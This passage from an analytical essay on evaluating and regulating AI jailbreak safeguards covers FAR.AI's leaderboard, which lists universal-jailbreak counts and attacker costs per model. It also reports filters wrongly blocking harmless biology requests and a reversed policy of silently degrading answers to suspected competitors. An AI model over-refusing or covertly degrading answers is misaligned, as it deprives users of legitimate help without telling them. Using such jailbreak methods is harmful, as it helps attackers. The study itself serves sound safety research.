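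Rosenthal and colleagues thought a system was unlikely to survive their own very powerful attacker unharmed, and that nobody could afford to test whether it would. They proposed the more modest goal of designing systems to fail slowly enough for people to step in. Anthropic similarly aims to make the remaining jailbreaks of Fable so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This is sensible, but it requires guessing how quickly attackers work and how much they can spend, which worst-case testing was supposed to avoid.

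### The cost of very strict safeguards

If one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless questions, it will block about 1,000 harmless questions for every malicious one it receives. The developer can make the filter stricter to catch better-disguised attacks, but that usually blocks more harmless questions too.

The strength of the assumed attacker matters here because a skilled attacker can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this as a reason for the model's broad filter, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The filter covered dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm, and, as a safety margin, questions that were very likely harmless, so people who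 asked Fable about their symptoms or lab results could get an answer from a weaker model. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that some users' sessions had stopped partway through a task.

The August update narrowed the safety margin and cut these diversions by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked. The 85% figure covers all diverted biology requests, harmless or not, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests the filter still catches.

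Some harms to legitimate users are harder to see. At launch, Anthropic also announced safeguards against people using Claude to develop competing models. These would make the model less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026), a blogger, quoted the company's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The next day Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported that the company had reversed the policy. The estimated share of traffic was small, but a researcher affected by mistake would have seen only worse answers and had nothing specific to complain about. Outsiders would have struggled to measure how often that happened.

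In the earlier experiments on AI agents, the Protect AI and PIGuard filters each cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded against them most of the time. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would provide even this limited protection if they were tuned to interrupt harmless work less often.

A test that counts only blocked attacks would give its best score to a model that refused everything. The index from Artificial Analysis therefore also measures how models respond to harmless requests, though it gives more weight to refusals of harmful ones. It currently concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the right answer clearer but leaves out the hardest cases for a biology filter, such as a vaccine researcher who needs to grow a dangerous virus.

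### Anthropic's release pause

When a filter can't yet separate harmful requests from harmless ones, a developer can block some harmless requests too or delay the model's release. Anthropic blocked harmless requests when it launched Fable 5 in June, and later explained that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said the classifiers still fell short of what the company thought stronger models needed.

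Amodei's standard rises with the model's capability, so a filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, even if the attackers are the same. Engineers similarly hold a hospital to a stricter standard than a barn. This reasoning does not assume the strongest possible attacker. Under a strict worst-case rule, a filter fails if anyone can beat it, whatever the model behind it can do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that developers can make the risks very small but never "precisely zero". A company that waited for zero risk would never have a reason to end the pause.

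In explaining the pause, Amodei refers to a standard but doesn't describe the attacker it is meant to stop. Outsiders can see that Anthropic gave up revenue to meet the standard, but they would need that description and the test results to judge whether the pause was too short or too long.

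## Requiring the same minimum of every developer

A government can require AI developers to make every model resist cheap, publicly known attacks that some companies already stop, even if it doesn't know how strong real attackers are. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published a minimum standard of this kind in July 2026 and tested leading models against it.

### The case for a common minimum

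People who work on AI security are far from agreeing on which adversary evaluations should assume. But almost any list of possible attackers includes someone with a few hundred dollars who copies tricks from public forums. A developer that can't stop this person will probably exceed any sensible target risk and will certainly fail a worst-case test.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's standard, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) accept that it is hard to say how much robustness is enough. They argue that a minimum is much simpler to set, because a developer can at least adopt the defences its competitors already use and have described publicly. A company would therefore find it hard to claim that meeting the minimum is impossible. It may still need time, since the strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests followed more than a year of work.

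The minimum has to cover every developer because someone refused by one model can try another. A shared minimum would also let outsiders compare companies. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers had usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not whether they are any good.

### How FAR.AI tested the models

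The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the team tried only 1,500. It picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 from techniques that tend to work.

The team tested each attack with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. In the remaining domains, the attack had to work on at least half of 24 new requests before the team tried all 72. An attack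 counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | None found |
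| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None found |

The previous Claude and GPT models also resisted every attack. Grok 4.5 resisted all the expert-built biology attacks, ten of which had been universal against Grok 4.3, but it did no better than its predecessor in the other four domains.

Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert-built attacks were universal, but only 2% of the random ones were. The two sets still tended to succeed on the same combinations of domain and vulnerable model, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations. A random search, which takes few resources, can therefore find where a model is weak, but it badly understates how easily an expert could exploit the weakness.

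Another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the answers. The team checked 600 of them by hand and found that the model had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, because the reviewers found no successful jailbreak among the 200 answers they checked from earlier Claude and GPT models.

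### What the dollar figures mean

The figures of $58 and $278 are averages, which the team calculated by dividing what it spent testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI said in its announcement that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report supports a narrower claim, because its average covers jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and the team found none that were universal in biology for Grok 4.5.

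A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the average also treats ten versions of one trick as ten discoveries. In Appendix B of their report, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what a careful attacker would spend. This attacker takes attacks from the pool in random order and tries each on eight requests. If it works on at least half, the attacker tests it on more, up to 103 in total, to confirm that it succeeds at least 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first one that passes. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

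cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × *N*/Σ*w* × *d*

*c* is the price of one request, *s* is the average chance that an attack passes the eight-request screen, and *N* is the number of attacks in the pool. Each attack's weight *w* is its chance of passing both the screen and the longer test. Σ*w* is therefore roughly the number of usable jailbreaks, and *N*/Σ*w* is how many attacks the attacker expects to try. The last factor, *d*, corrects for near-duplicates.

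Suppose a request costs five cents and one attack in ten passes the screen. The attacker then sends 17.5 requests per attack on average, which costs about 88 cents. If the pool has 1,000 attacks and Σ*w* is 20, the attacker expects to try 50 of them and spend about $44. A duplication factor of three would raise the estimate to about $131.

To calculate *d*, the team measured the overlap ρ between each pair of attacks. This is the number of techniques the two share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every attack uses. The factor is

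*d* = Σ*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼρᵢⱼ / Σ*w*ᵢ²

where the sum on top covers all pairs, including each attack paired with itself. For ten equally good jailbreaks with nothing in common, *d* is 1. If every two of them overlap by half, it is 5.5, and if all ten are identical it is 10, so the attacker pays as much as if the pool held only one.

This correction is debatable. An attacker who draws at random from the pool will find one of ten near-identical jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection of tricks, who may not have the one that all ten near-identical jailbreaks depend on.

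The table gives the estimates for the two models that broke, with and without the cheap screen.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
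| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every entry would be over $14,200. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions, but that of the domains is less stable. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24 per universal jailbreak. In the attacker model, it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken, presumably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar or barely passed.

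All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they include the price of queries but not the attacker's time. Timm and colleagues present them as a relative measure of difficulty for anyone without the toolkit.

### What zero successes can show

An attack that never works in a test may still work in the world. Suppose each attack drawn from a pool has the same chance *p* of being a universal jailbreak, and the draws are independent. The chance of finding none in *n* draws is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper bound, a tester looks for the value of *p* at which an empty result would occur only 5% of the time:

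(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the bound is 0.3%, so a pool of 100 million attacks could still contain up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool in the same way. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, 2% of random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of expert-built ones. The 500 expert-built attacks were not drawn at random, so their failure against Claude and GPT is encouraging but gives no such bound. Near-duplicates also weaken the result. If the 1,000 attacks fell into 100 families that each succeed or fail together, the tester would have only 100 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 3%.

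Appendix B uses the same rule for its lower bound on cost. With no successes, Σ*w* is close to zero and the estimated cost grows without limit, so Timm and colleagues substituted 3 for Σ*w* and got $14,200. They describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. The figure is better read as a lower bound on the average cost of a random search, because a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of attacks worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one that worked within the first 100.

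The test also can't rank models that never break. Grok 4.5 gets the same bound for biology as Claude Fable 5, although one may be far harder to jailbreak than the other.

### What a pass leaves out

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. Some included scripted follow-up messages, but none adapted to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the live model. They say these methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models but would have cost too much to run across so many attacks and requests. The omission is serious because a model that resists every fixed attack may still fail against adaptive ones, as Nasr and colleagues found.

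Other evidence points the same way. Days after the leaderboard appeared, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote an article saying that researchers consistently find ways around developers' safeguards (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). In a public contest in November 2026, attackers broke the most resistant of 24 models on 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant on 11.4%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Those were individual breaks, which are easier to achieve than universal jailbreaks.

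The leaderboard scores models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. Claude Fable 5's filters blocked every harmful request in the test, even those without a jailbreak, before the model began to answer. FAR.AI ran the test before Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August, so the result may not apply to the current version.

FAR.AI replies that the standard is "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It says it deliberately held some attacks back, and it plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve. In its view, a failure is informative even though a pass is not, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with a known defence. It recommends several layers of defence, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors of a model's reasoning or internal signals.

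This is a good answer for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is weaker when a government uses the results. FAR.AI suggests that officials could make the minimum a condition of public contracts. A purchasing officer who sees that a model has passed may not ask what the test omitted.

The minimum also depends on competitors' defences rather than attackers' abilities. If an attack that took few resources worked on every company's model, there would be no proven defence to copy, so the standard would have no basis for requiring one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar complaint when it limited the threat it officially assumed to what private guards could reasonably defeat.

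### The unpublished American framework

A regulator setting such a minimum could publish the techniques but draw new combinations of them for each test, so that developers could not simply block a known list of messages. It would also have to decide how many combinations to draw. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one attack in 1,000 works takes about 3,000 independent draws with no successful attack.

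The US government has so far kept its requirements secret. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models lasting up to 30 days, but explicitly did not create a mandatory licence. In practice, companies have had little freedom to decline. The government restricted Anthropic's models that month, and OpenAI, under official pressure, at first gave GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

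The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers and who may read it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework.

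Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework specifies an attacker. The public details concern capability. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring what leading models can do, and Just Security describes the planned benchmark as a way to detect when a model has crossed a dangerous cybersecurity threshold. The benchmark could show that a model needs strong safeguards, but not how strong an attacker those safeguards would stop.

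Some secrecy is reasonable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps some details secret, but it publishes a general description of the attacker, and AI developers would benefit from at least that much notice. The June action against Anthropic did not rest on formal testing or agreed thresholds, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Under a published rule like FAR.AI's, both sides could have checked whether the Amazon researchers' technique worked on 75% of a fixed set of cyber requests.

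That criterion would not have determined how much harm the technique could do. A common measure of what a jailbreak lets someone achieve could provide that information, and Axios reported that Anthropic was working on one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress have proposed to strengthen the testing of advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

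| Bill | Who would test models | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |

This comparison does not show that any of the bills specifies an attacker. The new regulator or the organisations doing the tests would probably make that choice. The SAFE AI Act offers the clearest route to a common minimum, because the government would write standards that every covered model had to meet. However, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and FAR.AI's results for the two Grok models suggest how much safeguards can change between releases.

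Supporters of the FRONTIER Act distrust fixed rules for this reason. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued that the technology moves faster than any law, and that a competitive market of independent verifiers would work better. But if developers can choose their verifier, one that assumes a weaker attacker will pass more models and may win more customers. A common minimum would limit this by requiring every verifier to test the attacks that need few resources. Verifiers could still compete on how well they look for new attacks.

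Developers may face the same problem before any bill passes. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Two auditors who assumed different attackers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

State laws don't yet set such a minimum. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws help outsiders learn what a company has promised, but the standard it discloses can be weak. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could demand more than a federal minimum.

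A law may also exempt some developers. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act applied only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Exempting small companies spares them the expense of testing, but attackers care about what a model can do for them, whatever its developer earns.

### How building codes bind every builder

A common minimum would prevent AI developers from saving money by assuming a weaker attacker than their competitors do. Similarly, everyone who designs a house in New York City under the ASCE 7 building standard must allow for the same wind, so no builder can offer a lower price by assuming milder weather.

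Building codes apply to every builder but hold a hospital to a stricter standard than a house. FAR.AI tries the same attacks on every model and applies the same 75% criterion, whatever harm each model could help someone do. A regulator could copy the risk categories in building codes by requiring all models to resist fixed attacks that need few resources, and the most capable models to resist adaptive attacks as well.

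Engineers generally regard an ordinary building that meets the building code as safe enough to live in, whereas FAR.AI says that meeting its standard does not guarantee security. The code and the standard both draw on existing practice, but engineers had decades of it. AI developers have used the best of today's safeguards for little more than a year, against attackers who are still learning.

An AI minimum that covers only one country leaves attackers free to use models from elsewhere. It is also hard to apply to open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards that a test would measure. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. FAR.AI tested only closed models, and it used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, to write the harmful requests for its test.

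## Whether the frequency of attacks can be estimated

A developer that uses return period to choose which attacker to assume has to estimate how often people will attack. Terrorism analysts have argued for about two decades over whether anyone can do this. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked the danger from 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Experts estimated how often a group would attack and the probability of each later step, including the terrorists' other decisions. A computer model then combined these estimates, much as engineers combine the probabilities of possible failures in a nuclear reactor.

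### The case for assigning probabilities

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They used a standard formula:

risk = P(attack) × P(success if attacked) × consequences

On one view, a probability describes what the analyst knows, so estimating the chance that a group will choose to attack is no different in principle from estimating the chance of an accident. An engineer can give a pump a 1% chance of failing this year even though it may already have a crack that is certain to break it. Similarly, an analyst can give a 5% chance to an attack that a group has already decided to carry out or decided against.

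Analysts can also account for the attacker's intelligence. DHS (2008) wrote that the experts consulted for its ranking had discussed terrorists' aims and decision-making before giving their estimates, and had real, if incomplete, information about what such groups do.

A government that guards ports more heavily than stadiums is acting as if it had compared the two risks, whether or not it wrote down any numbers. With written estimates, other people can at least check the comparison.

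### The case against

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, told DHS not to use the ranking. The committee objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events. It wrote that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It said analysts should work out what terrorists want and what they can see of the defences, and derive the likely choice from that. The committee also wanted DHS to drop the stage that estimated how often groups would attack, which it called a distraction. The model allowed for repeated attacks, but the committee thought every assumption in it would change after the first attack.

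*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) develops the objection with invented examples. (Gerald Brown had served on the committee.) In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the terrorists learn the ranking. They avoid the top two, which they expect to be well defended, and the bottom two, which look too difficult. They choose the middle one, so the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. Terrorists who trust their own judgement less might instead choose whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed. The ranking would then come true even if the defender had made it at random.

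Unlike these examples, the next one doesn't require the attacker to see the analysis. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Without any defence, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split its budget, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks better for the attacker, so on a simple analysis the defender should concentrate on B. But that analysis ignores the possibility that the attacker can find out in advance whether a plan will work. Brown and Cox calculate the result when the attacker can check only B, and the same arithmetic gives the other two rows of the table.

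| What the attacker can check first | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths if the defender concentrates on B | Expected deaths if the defender splits its budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker picks A if both plans will work and doesn't attack if neither will. The defender knows the same things about the two plans in every row, yet the chance of attack A ranges from zero to 40%. Brown and Cox therefore advise a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can check to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here is splitting the budget.

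Someone planning to use AI in a crime can often test a jailbreak with little effort before building a plan around it, or wait until somebody publishes a better one. Brown and Cox point out that patient attackers succeed more often because they wait for good conditions, so the chance of success "if attacked" also depends on how the attacker decides when to act.

Past records can also mislead. In another example, the defender has records of about 2,100 attacks but can't tell which attackers were well trained.

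| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B. A has a high success rate in the bottom row only because the elite attackers usually choose it, so the defender would wrongly conclude from that row that it is far more vulnerable to A. If the defender strengthened A and attackers moved to B, they would succeed roughly twice as often. An AI developer could make the same mistake by pooling skilled and unskilled users when comparing how often different jailbreaks worked.

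### Replies on both sides

DHS replied that the committee's alternatives also relied on an unrealistic assumption, that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage. Biological attacks involve many complicated steps, and even the US government, after a decade of building models, could not always predict the consequences. Analysts would need data on what terrorists believed would happen, which DHS said did not exist. It also said that a simpler method, which scored the agents on several criteria, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This is some reassurance, but the two methods could agree because they rely on the same mistaken assumptions about terrorists.

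In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a response to a letter from Ezell and a co-author, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the attackers have. They also cited Philip Tetlock's research, which they summarised as showing that experts predict political and military decisions slightly worse than random guessing. High accuracy on past data may not make a forecast useful. Developers of a US military system for forecasting crises found that they could nearly reach its target of 80% accuracy with a crude model that relied largely on what had happened before. That model missed the events that mattered, which were the start of each new conflict and the end of each existing one.

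Brown and Cox's examples are convincing against a fixed probability of attack, but less so against probabilities in general. Their own solution uses the 30% and 60% chances of success, and they accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. The Research Council's committee also thought probability theory suited the task. The two sides mainly disagree about whether experts should estimate the attacker's choice directly or derive it from the attacker's aims and information.

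Whether an AI developer needs to know how often people attack depends on the decision it is making. A developer choosing between two filters may not need to. If the total number of attacks doubles and the mix stays the same, both filters prevent twice as many breaches, and the better one is still better. A developer trying to limit breaches to 0.05 a year needs the total, which can't be estimated from a model of attackers' preferences between targets.

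### Asking how frequent attacks would have to be

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, offer a way to use frequency without first estimating it. They calculate how many attacks would have to occur for a defence to be worth its cost, and then ask whether that number is plausible. If a defence costs *C* a year and removes a fraction *R* of the risk, and each successful attack causes a loss *L*, the break-even number of attacks a year is

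*N* = *C* / (*L* × *R*)

*N* is the number of attacks that would succeed without the defence. One cost-benefit analysis estimated that the US was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism in 2010 than before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and assumed that this extra spending halved the risk. To justify the spending, *N* would have had to be 300 attacks a year like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which the analysis estimated cost about $500 million. It judged that number implausible. In the 12 years after September 2001, it counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the US, with 19 people killed. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget was easier to justify. If it removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by preventing one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years.

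An AI developer could do the same calculation. Suppose a stricter cyber filter would cost $20 million a year, including the work lost when it blocks harmless requests, and would halve the number of successful attacks on hospitals, each of which costs $100 million. The filter would break even at 20 / (100 × 0.5) = 0.4 attacks a year, or one every two and a half years. In the earlier example with three classes of attacker, the developer expected 0.26 breaches a year, so the filter would not be worth its cost. But experts who disagreed by a factor of three about that figure would disagree about whether to build the filter.

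The same experts might disagree far more about the chance of a pandemic and still reach the same decision. Suppose a biology filter costs $100 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk of an epidemic that would cost $1 trillion. It breaks even if the yearly chance of the epidemic is 0.1%. Righetti's range for lone attackers with substantial AI help is 0.15% to 13%, so the filter would be worth its cost anywhere in that range. The weak point is the assumption that the filter removes a tenth of the risk. At the bottom of the range, AI may be adding so little of the risk that no filter could remove that much.

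The method therefore works best when the break-even number is far from any believable estimate. It also requires a figure for the loss, which may be just as disputed. Mueller and Stewart cite one estimate that a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station might cost $5 trillion, and at that figure one such attack every 33 years would justify the whole $75 billion.

### What the records of AI misuse leave out

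Developers, governments and experts all produce information about attackers, but they count different things.

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | Campaigns that a developer detected and chose to describe | Undetected campaigns, and those on other companies' models |
| Account bans | Accounts that broke the rules | How many people were behind them, and how serious their plans were |
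| Government incident data | Reported attacks and criminal cases | Attempts that failed quietly, and whether the attacker used AI |
| Expert estimates | Judgements about all attackers, including future ones | Any direct observation of those attackers |

Threat reports give the most detail about how people misuse models. In their paper on quantitative risk models, Murray and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on what the company called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. A single report like this shows that such an attack can happen, but not how often. To study attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, other researchers have used a larger collection of cases from Google's threat intelligence group and its security company Mandiant. Researchers who turn cases into a rate have to decide whether a group that attacks 30 organisations has made one attempt or 30.

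Ban counts are easy to misread because they depend on how closely the developer is looking. If bans rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, the number of attackers may have doubled, or the developer may have started catching 40% of them instead of 20%. In general,

detected attempts = λ × *d*

where λ is the true number of attempts and *d* is the share that the developer detects. If a developer finds 40 serious attempts a year and *d* could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 400. The most capable attackers are probably the hardest to detect, so the count is least reliable for the people who could do the most harm.

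Criminal records have similar gaps. Mueller and Stewart report an FBI estimate that only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges, because prosecutors often bring simpler charges. Someone who used a chatbot to write malware might likewise appear in court records only as a fraudster.

An analyst can adjust for missing cases, but only by guessing how many there are. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) starts from 83 confirmed cases in which US defence insiders leaked information between 1985 and 2017. Among two to three million staff, that is about one leaker per million people a year. Bryant then supposes that nine in ten leakers were never caught, which raises the yearly rate to one in 100,000, or a 0.2% chance that someone leaks from a system with 200 operators. The adjustment is useful here because even a pessimistic guess leaves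 the risk low. Bryant does not calculate the chance that an outside adversary decides to attack, and leaves that to intelligence experts.

Records of attacks can't include people who have never attempted one. Some may have been put off by the safeguards, while others may be waiting for a more capable model. They matter because some may start after a developer releases a model or loosens a filter, and the developer wants to know what will happen then. Mueller and Stewart doubt that security measures have deterred many terrorists, since there were few plots even in the months before the new measures took effect. They also doubt claims that plots were stopped in secret, because police usually publicise the plots they stop. These arguments are harder to apply to AI misuse, because a bombing is hard to miss but a developer may never learn that someone got useful help from its model.

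### SaferAI's cyber risk models

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that AI risk models must lean heavily on experts at first because there are so few precedents. Murray and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, did this for the nine cyberattack scenarios mentioned earlier, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each they estimated yearly damage as

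damage = actors × attempts per actor × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ) × damage per success

The probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. Small disagreements about these probabilities compound. A five-step attack succeeds about 8% of the time if each step has a 60% chance of success, and about 17% of the time if each has a 70% chance.

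The team first estimated each number for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using case studies and figures from police, government agencies and security companies. It then asked how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty on one of two hacking benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess, a range, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their differences and answered again. The process took eight weeks, so for the other scenarios the team had language models play the experts, and one human expert looked for implausible values.

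In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated more damage when attackers used the best AI of late 2025 than when they used none. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such obvious limit. The experts also disagreed more as the assumed AI became more capable. The language models gave narrower ranges than the experts did, and often lower estimates for the quantities, but their narrower ranges aren't evidence that they were more accurate.

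Multiplying uncertain numbers produces a very uncertain result. Suppose each of the four parts of the formula could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the product could be wrong by a factor of nine, or by a factor of 81 if the errors are instead all in the same direction.

SaferAI's models treat the numbers as independent. One critic objected, in a public exchange with the team, that the number of attacks would rise sharply if attacks became very profitable, while defenders who were losing a lot of money would spend more on security. Cox (2008) made a similar objection to terrorism models in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*. For example, suppose that in half of all years there are 100 attacks costing $10 million each, and in the other half there are 10 attacks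 costing $1 million each. Average damage is $505 million a year, but multiplying the average number of attacks (55) by the average cost ($5.5 million) gives only about $303 million.

The team accepted that independence is a limiting assumption, but replied that modelling the connections would mean asking experts for more numbers, which they might estimate badly. The critic preferred to ask experts directly about total damage, so that they could take the connections into account. The team answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that separate answers show where experts disagree. Seeing those disagreements is useful, but experts who agree on every narrow question may still reject the formula that combines their answers. The team has not yet compared the models' results with real incidents, which would be a better test than either argument.

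The models also assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they are using an altered open-weight model. A developer could therefore use the estimates of how many people would attack, but would have to measure separately how many attackers its safeguards would stop.

### How this compares with wind engineering

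Wind engineers also estimate events they have never observed. They extrapolate from short records and simulate hurricanes, much as SaferAI simulates attacks. Extrapolation alone is therefore not a good reason to reject estimates of attack frequency.

Engineers can check their estimates better because they have records from hundreds of stations, and storms, unlike attacks, aren't deliberately concealed. According to Mueller and Stewart, another National Research Council committee reviewed DHS's methods in 2010 and said that those for natural hazards "have been validated empirically", but found none for terrorism that were adequate for making decisions. For AI the record is even shorter. By the rule of three, four years without an epidemic caused with a chatbot's help would show only that such epidemics happen less than about 0.75 times a year. Every value in Righetti's range is well below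 that limit, so the record can't help anyone choose between them.

Mistakes about frequency also matter less in wind engineering than in AI security. Wind speed rises slowly with the return period, so an engineer who gets the return period badly wrong still gets the speed roughly right. Nobody has found a similar rule for attackers. A developer that doesn't know whether a once-in-20-years attacker belongs to RAND's third class or its fifth could misjudge the attacker's budget by a factor of 1,000.

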